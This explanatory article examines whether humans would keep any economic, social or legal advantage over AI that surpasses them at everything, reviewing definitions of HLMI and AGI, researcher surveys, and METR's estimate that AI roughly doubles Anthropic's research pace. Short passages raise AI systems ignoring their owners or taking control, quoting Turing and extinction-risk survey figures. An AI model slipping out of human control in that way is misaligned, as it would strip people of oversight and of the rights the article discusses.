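# Whether humans will keep any advantage over AI that outperforms them at everything

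## What the question means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as translating a letter, playing chess or reading an X-ray. Machines already beat the best people at some of these tasks, and many AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at all the rest within the next hundred years. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether there would then still be any work, or any other role or position, in which it helps to be human.

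"Advantage" has at least four ordinary meanings, and the question contradicts itself under only one of them, which is being better at doing something. If machines do everything better than people, then by definition people have no advantage of that kind.

### Four senses of advantage

The most obvious kind of advantage is doing a task better. A trained typist, for example, might type ten pages in an hour while a beginner types three. Economists call this an absolute advantage, which means producing more with the same time or resources. If AI outperforms people at everything, then by definition humans have no absolute advantage left. Some people doubt that premise and argue that humans will keep an absolute advantage in certain abilities that will stay out of reach of machines.

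A person can also have an advantage at a task by giving up less to do it. A head chef may peel potatoes faster than the kitchen porter, but she leaves the peeling to him because the restaurant would lose an hour of her cooking for every hour she peeled, and it loses very little when he does it. What someone gives up by using time or resources for one thing instead of another is the opportunity cost, and whoever has the lower opportunity cost at a task has the comparative advantage in it. The porter has the comparative advantage in peeling even if he is worse than the chef at every job in the kitchen. People can have this kind of advantage over AI only if AI has something better to do with its time, which for a machine means its compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. If compute were unlimited, AI could cook and peel at once and would give up nothing by peeling. Having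 work also doesn't determine how much it pays. Economists track that through the labour share, the part of an economy's total income that goes to workers as wages, which could in principle shrink to almost nothing while everybody still had something to do.

People also value some things because a human does them. Crowds watch sprinters even though a motorbike is faster, and adding a faster machine to the race would not improve it, because the spectators came to see people run.

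Finally, a person may hold a right, a duty or a piece of property that no machine holds. A landlady collects rent because she owns the flat, even if she is hopeless at building, letting or repairing flats. This advantage is real but very unevenly spread, because someone who owns nothing collects no rent. Neither the landlady nor the sprinter loses anything merely because machines improve, though a change in the law could ruin the landlady, as a change in what people want could ruin the sprinter.

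### HLMI, full automation of labour and AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, has the most exact wording of the premise. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

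Both instructions limit what we can learn from the forecasts. Under the jury exception, HLMI could arrive while every juror and sprinter was still human, without making any forecast wrong. A robot that could wire a house better and more cheaply than an electrician would count as soon as someone could build it, because of the word "feasibility", even if no electrician had yet lost a job.

The meaning of HLMI also depends heavily on the wage used to judge "more cheaply", which the definition doesn't specify. A machine may cost less than a worker at today's wage but more than the same worker at half that wage. On a strict reading, machines would undercut people at any wage a person could live on, so people's comparative advantage would be worth little to them. If respondents had today's wages in mind, people might still find work after HLMI by accepting lower pay.

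The survey also covered full automation of labour, the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The same two instructions applied. The forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour. One would expect the dates to be closer, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what accounts for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain some of the delay, but the survey had told respondents to disregard deployment.

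Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common of the three terms and by far the most loosely defined. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition to 1997 writing on international security, which described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists who write about the end of work usually use a stricter definition that covers all or nearly all economically useful work.

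Other definitions don't refer to the economy. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google's, which concerns "most cognitive tasks", and points out that company definitions of this sort don't specify whether to compare AI with the best human at each task, an average one, or one picked at random. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI with top experts in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

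| Term | Whose definition | Which tasks | Which humans | Cheaper too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | every task | human workers | yes |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | every occupation | human workers | yes |
| AGI | OpenAI | most economically valuable work | unspecified | not stated |
| AGI | Google, as quoted in *Pathways to AGI* | most cognitive tasks | unspecified | not stated |
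| AGI | *A Definition of AGI* | core cognitive abilities | a well-educated adult | no |
| AGI | *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | virtually all cognitive tasks | top human experts | not stated |

The word "cognitive" makes the largest difference. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. An AI could meet all three of the cognitive definitions and still be unable to fit a boiler. Plumbers would then keep an absolute advantage, which the definition of HLMI rules out.

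These definitions differ so much that the same system can count as AGI under one but not another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the claim alone, so the exact tally should be treated with some caution, but disagreement over what counts as AGI is easy to see elsewhere. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president,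 Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Some of the confusion comes from treating "general" and "better than people" as the same property. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots) could attempt almost any task but did most of them badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws this contrast in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, and on that basis says AGI arrived several years ago. Someone can agree with him and still think that machines are a long way from outperforming people at everything, which requires both properties.

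Two forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workplaces, and when it measurably changes the economy. When American factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adopters. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

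### Medians and the hundred-year horizon

Most of the dates in this debate are medians. A forecaster's median is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If her median is 2047, she may still see a fair chance of the event happening as early as 2032 and a fair chance of it happening as late as 2090, so the median is not a prediction that it will happen in that year.

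A group forecast has to combine individual answers. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher either for the years by which they would put the chance at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, or for the chance they would give for each of three set years. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50 per cent. A gamma curve always approaches 100 per cent eventually. Researchers who thought that machines would never do everything could therefore express this only by giving low odds or very distant years, and their fitted curves would still imply that it happens extremely late.

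The difference between "late" and "never" hardly matters to anyone planning the next decade, but it does matter over a hundred years. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, writing in Information Age in 2025, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus expects machines to match human intelligence in "maybe 10 or 100 years from now". Both ends of that range fall within the next hundred years, as does the forecast of 2116 for full automation of labour. Someone who says "not soon" has therefore accepted the premise and only put off the date. To reject the premise, one has to show that something about certain tasks will keep them beyond machines for more than a century, or for good. It isn't enough to point out that progress is slower than the companies promise.

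### What the question takes for granted

Two assumptions run through what follows. One is that AI systems do what their owners ask. The other comes from the survey, where the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". (The questions on full automation of labour carried no such line, which may be one source of the seventy-year gap.)

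These assumptions leave out a lot. A world war or a severe pandemic would presumably count as a disruption, but it is less clear whether a deliberate halt to AI development would. Sarma and colleagues list other things that could stall progress, including a technical plateau, shortages of compute, tighter credit and a public backlash.

The assumption that AI is obedient is the larger of the two. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Humans would keep no advantage if they were extinct, and legal ownership would mean little if AI ignored it. Any answer about what advantages people keep therefore assumes that they have kept control of AI. The assumption also raises the issue of who owns the AI, since it could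 obey a few people perfectly and do nothing for the others.

### Turing's prediction and the present positions

The expectation that machines will overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 essay published after his death, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machines could learn from experience, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". That May he gave a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?", one of five by British computing pioneers that Jones (2004) reconstructs from the transcripts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. The physicist Douglas Hartree had said in the first talk that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing replied that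 people who give a machine orders need not know what the consequences will be, and that a machine which did something interesting and unforeseen would deserve the credit. He also said that a digital computer could stand in for any rival calculating machine but would not replace a bulldozer, which is roughly the distinction still made between cognitive tasks and all tasks.

People disagree about when AI will outperform humans and what advantages humans would keep afterwards. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work down. By this they mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Other specialists expect the broader milestones to take decades. Some people hold that certain abilities will stay human whatever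 happens. Others accept that AI will have every ability and argue instead from comparative advantage, people's wish to deal with other people, or moral and legal reasons for keeping some decisions, and the ownership of things, in human hands. Walsh expects whatever people still make by hand to become "rarer and reassuringly expensive". The most common reply to all these arguments is that some work may well remain for people but may not pay enough to live on.

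## The case that machines will surpass people at everything within years

Forecasters who expect AI to outperform people within a few years mostly base their forecasts on a feedback loop inside AI companies, which use AI to help with AI research. If this speeds up the research, better systems arrive sooner and take over more of it, which speeds it up again, until human researchers are no longer needed. The forecasters expect these systems to then master the rest of science and office work and design capable robots, which would take over physical work.

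Outside researchers have closely examined only the start of this sequence, mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. There is good evidence that AI does a growing share of the work there, and fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. Estimates of how much of the improvement comes from AI rely on informed judgement. The later steps, from a superhuman AI researcher to a robot electrician, are extrapolation.

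### How the loop would work

Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement in AI takes more work than the last, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI companies used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. AI now adds research labour too, and it adds more as the models improve. This feedback loop keeps accelerating progress if the added labour grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and otherwise the speed-up fades.

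Some forecasters think that better software could keep the acceleration going without additional chips, a scenario they call a software-only singularity. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which this leads in around a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. But the model assumes that a software-only singularity is possible, which people dispute.

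Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known account of where the loop might lead, a scenario called *AI 2027*. Lifland, one of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted to follow events all the way through because hardly anyone else had. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then all predicted AGI within five years. The title refers to the year the writers thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later, because a long tail of late dates puts a forecast's median after its most likely year.

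### What METR measured at Anthropic

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of it. The company warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines of code, not their value.

A better test is whether the models themselves improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no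 payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on a single scale. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the same tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The result also depends on whether one counts models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is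 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks runs at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

A company could also speed up simply by spending more on training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, with other causes more important in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. (She works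 at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.)

Anthropic's figures are at least consistent with METR's. In August 2026 the company said in a public report that the speed-up from AI was large but had not reached a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the confidential version, where its central estimate was just under two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

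### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the pace of the researchers. Cotra's reasoning starts from the fact that a model's ability depends on both the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. The algorithms in turn depend on two inputs, the labour of researchers and the compute for their experiments. If both matter equally, then

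pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows as usual, making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries have also become harder during the months of rapid progress, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

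The two numbers are surprisingly close, but neither is reliable. People answered the polls by reacting with an emoji in the office chat, and METR treats the results as very rough evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests the claim by asking what researchers would give up to keep their AI. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He now calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment compute, than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount or 30 per cent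 of its compute to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The total gain from AI must be larger, because the question excludes the gains GPT-5.2 had already brought, but the acceleration METR found also happened mostly in the past year.

His other objection concerns experiment compute. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experiment compute, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more of it. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the labour required, from nine times to four and a half. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli concludes that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. He is inferring what Anthropic probably did from its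 incentives, since its actual spending on experiments is not public. If he is right, the loop still exists, but it depends partly on chips, which the company has to buy and which cannot copy themselves.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and five days later the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped progress up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. (The added 0.7 is roughly 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate.) They reckon this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

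The size of the speed-up surprised the forecasters. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had left their dates almost unchanged. Even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. The whole group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work substantially. They hope that happens, and are calling for a pause.

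They reached the date in several ways, including by extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
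| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the rows depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. If those are wrong, the dates will be wrong together. The dates could be too early, because staff may overrate their own speed-up, or too late, because most of the simple trend lines ignore further acceleration from automation. The full model gives a later date when it must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

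The group's next milestone after the superhuman researcher is what it calls top-expert-dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work. The group puts the chance that this arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. It also warns that it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, and it reached no strong conclusions about why the old model had failed. The biggest single reason for the new dates was METR's assessment, and most of the key evidence for that assessment is not public.

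### Other forecasters

By 19 November the story had reached the military publication Defense One, where *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks the moves towards earlier dates are broadly right and that people should have made many of them months ago, based on what the companies were telling them.

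The companies had been predicting rapid progress. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered this unlikely in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, sees about a 60 per cent chance that AI will be improving itself without human help by the end of 2028. Company leaders see data that nobody else sees, but they also use such predictions to raise money. That motive doesn't explain everything they say. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

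These dates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts named researchers' median forecasts from 2023 to April 2026. It applies one definition to all of them, that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, although this fits some of their forecasts only loosely. Between 2023 and 2025 most of the researchers moved to earlier dates, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the forecasting community Metaculus all moved to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date made it earlier.

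The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the same swing in mood. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, caused excitement in early 2025, but by the end of that year people's forecast timelines were even longer than before the models appeared. In early 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This shift had a more definite cause, as new models had completed longer programming tasks than he and his colleagues expected.

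FutureSearch's writer says good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, yet admits to having a fair idea of it. Forecast dates did move earlier again in November. But they moved later during 2025 and earlier twice in 2026, and they could easily move later again if the next few models disappoint.

A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. In January 2026, Kokotajlo put the 10th and 90th percentiles of his forecast for superintelligence at 2027 and 2195, and Lifland put his at 2028 and 2165. Both therefore saw at least a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would take longer than the hundred years at issue here or never arrive. Newspapers tended to report only the shift in the medians, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says their articles contained substantial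 errors.

AI safety leaders as a group give somewhat later dates than the AI Futures Project's new ones. A February 2026 survey covered people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about catastrophic risks, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. The middle half of the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037, and the same range for a 25% chance ran from about 2028 to 2032. These ranges show how much the respondents differ from one another, not how unsure each of them is. Many people enter this field because they already expect powerful AI fairly soon, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among randomly chosen experts would be. The much larger survey of AI researchers in general by Grace and colleagues found later dates and far more disagreement.

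### From AI research to every other task

If the loop works and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will be better than people at one occupation. Tadepalli thinks that people with short and long timelines really disagree about the next step, to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. METR's assessment has no bearing on that step. Someone who expected AI to stall outside AI research has no reason to change her mind because AI research has sped up.

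AI research is unusually well suited to automation. The experiments run on computers, many results come with a score, and a failed attempt uses only some compute. By contrast, a teacher may wait years to learn whether a lesson helped, and more thinking won't make patients in a drug trial recover faster. The data needed to train a machine for such work is often private or was never recorded.

Even within software, AI's ability is very uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the length of job that AI can complete half the time on different kinds of task, measured by how long the job would take a person. For programming tasks whose results are easy to check, that length seems to be around twenty times as long as for METR's standard tasks, though the writer had expected a factor of about four. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it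 is a half to a third as long as for METR's. If those ratios hold, an AI that can complete a hundred-hour job that is easy to check can complete only about two hours of ordinary company work.

The forecasters answer that a superhuman AI researcher would work on these weaknesses. Mowshowitz expects it to build better AI and so quickly reach superiority at all digital tasks, and the AI Futures Project's model treats that step as another milestone of AI research. Human learning supports their case. People learn a trade from a few years of practice, on far less data than current models use, so a method for learning that efficiently must be possible, and finding it is a research problem. We can only guess whether a machine could find it in months, because nobody has yet observed a superhuman AI researcher at work.

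Experiments could hold the loop back before it got that far. A thousand brilliant researchers with one laboratory still have to take turns using it, and the speed of the chips limits how fast a training run can finish. Defenders of the short dates reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, which is why the AI Futures Project's forecasts give so much weight to research taste. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes, however, that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. Even a year without bottlenecks would not be enough to get from AI research to every human task.

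Machines will take longer still to surpass people at physical work. Lifland and colleagues describe their top-expert-dominating AI in one place as better than experts at "virtually all tasks" and in another as able to automate all white-collar work. An AI that met only the second, narrower description could arrive before 2028 and leave every roofer, nurse and electrician with an absolute advantage. The odds of 35 to 65 per cent therefore don't apply to HLMI, which covers manual tasks too.

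Reaching HLMI would require robots that are more skilled than these workers and cheaper to employ. AI could design the robots, plan the factories and direct the people who build them. But it would still have to wait for concrete to set and for mines to produce more metal, and it would have to test its designs on real roofs and real patients. HLMI requires only that such robots be feasible, but the first ones produced would probably be expensive, as new machines usually are, and a robot that costs more than an electrician would not count. These delays could add years or decades to the date, but they wouldn't obviously add a century, because people already know how to build factories and mines.

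## The case that it will take decades or longer

The forecasts for 2027 come from a few people who follow the AI companies closely. Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 put even odds on HLMI by 2047, and in spring 2026 an expert panel gave a similar date for a milestone that leaves out physical work. Both groups answered before METR assessed Anthropic, and the 2023 survey predates all the progress METR measured. If METR is right about the acceleration, these dates may well be too late. But some reasons for expecting a long wait have little to do with the pace of AI research.

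### Three surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues asked researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 they approached people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 they expanded the survey to six venues, and 2,778 took part. Researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain why the predicted dates moved.

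| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In their 2023 answers, the researchers as a group also thought very early dates unlikely but possible, giving a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of full automation of labour by 2037.

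The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by thirteen years in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date came forward by only one year, and for 11 of them the date moved later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates could not have come forward by thirteen. Still, the mismatch suggests that researchers' long-range dates reflect a general impression of AI progress more than a detailed view of what machines have yet to learn.

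The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI, putting it at 2040, 17 years ahead. The other half gave the chance of HLMI by set years, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years ahead. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers did move towards earlier dates.

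Some of the 2023 answers now look very cautious. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. An AI-assisted proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

They were also unsure about the feedback loop that the 2027 forecasts depend on. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that the argument for this loop, in which AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, was broadly correct. Assuming HLMI existed, the median respondent saw only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years later, and a 60 per cent chance thirty years later.

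An older survey gave a similar date for an easier milestone. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) approached 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They too used the name HLMI, but for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave this even odds by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Seven respondents ticked a box marked "never" when asked about even odds, and 28, or about one in six, did so when asked about a 90 per cent chance.

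Doubt had been much more common in an unpublished poll that Müller and Bostrom obtained from a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of 123 people there, 50 said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years. The later respondents were different people answering a different question, so the comparison is loose, but few of them rejected the idea outright.

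### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations appeared in all three surveys and was never less than sixty years. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes in the preprint of the 2023 survey.

Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions. Before respondents gave a date for full automation of labour, they gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They also named a job they expected to be among the last automated, and gave a date for it. Someone who has just predicted that novelists won't be automated until 2100 can hardly say that machines will be able to do every job by 2050. People answering the HLMI question were not first asked to think of the hardest case.

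Respondents' own answers count against another possible explanation for the late date, that they thought of physical work when they pictured occupations but not when they pictured tasks. When they named the jobs that would be automated last, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. Building trades did not make the top five, and more people would presumably have named plumbers and roofers if physical work had been the reason. Many of these AI researchers also put work like their own last, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be among the first professions that machines master.

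Finally, some respondents may have instead estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. This seems quite likely, since even Sarma and colleagues misread the question that way. Nobody can tell from the answers how many respondents did so.

### What happens when the answers are pooled

Adamczewski (2024) treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question and combines the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys. He was partly reacting to how people used the results. Of seven papers that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and none gave only the date for full automation of labour.

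Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight, drew a curve exactly through each respondent's three answers (the gamma curves had often missed one of them), and took the median of the curves instead of their average. This gives a 20 per cent chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Taking the median changed the result a lot, while the exact curves made little difference. He has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement.

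Averaging gives more weight to people who think the event is very far off. With the original method, the chance of HLMI reaches 80 per cent in 2110, but the chance of full automation of labour doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843. The pooled figure of 80 per cent by 2103 therefore depends heavily on a choice of method that its author isn't sure about. Pooling also assumes that both groups were answering the same question. If some people were really predicting adoption, the pooled date mixes when machines will be able to do the work with when they will be doing it.

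The disagreement between respondents is more informative than any of the combined dates. In Adamczewski's pooled results, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1 per cent chance by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60 per cent. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25 per cent to 100 per cent. On full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, opinion split into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty. An average date of 2116 describes the view of almost nobody in either camp.

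Researchers did not seem to realise how much their views differed. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44 per cent answered "not much" and only 10 per cent "a lot".

The raw answers are the most direct evidence for a long wait. Adamczewski reports that when the 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that machines would be able to do every job within fifty years (full automation of labour), the median answer was 10 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the median answer of 50 per cent when the survey asked for the chance of HLMI within forty years.

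Formal models are also inconclusive. Grace and colleagues list several from a 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues, with median dates from 2052 to later than 3000. The 2052 date comes from a method called biological anchors, which estimates when computers will have as much computing capacity as the brain seems to use. According to Sarma and colleagues, the same kind of model gives a date of around 2030 when updated with more recent trends.

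### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding measured record of predicting events) and 1,400 members of the American public.

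The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

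The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

Those years are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying each percentage by 0.8 puts it back:

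- by 2039: 0.8 × 25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75 = 60 per cent

Even odds then fall in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

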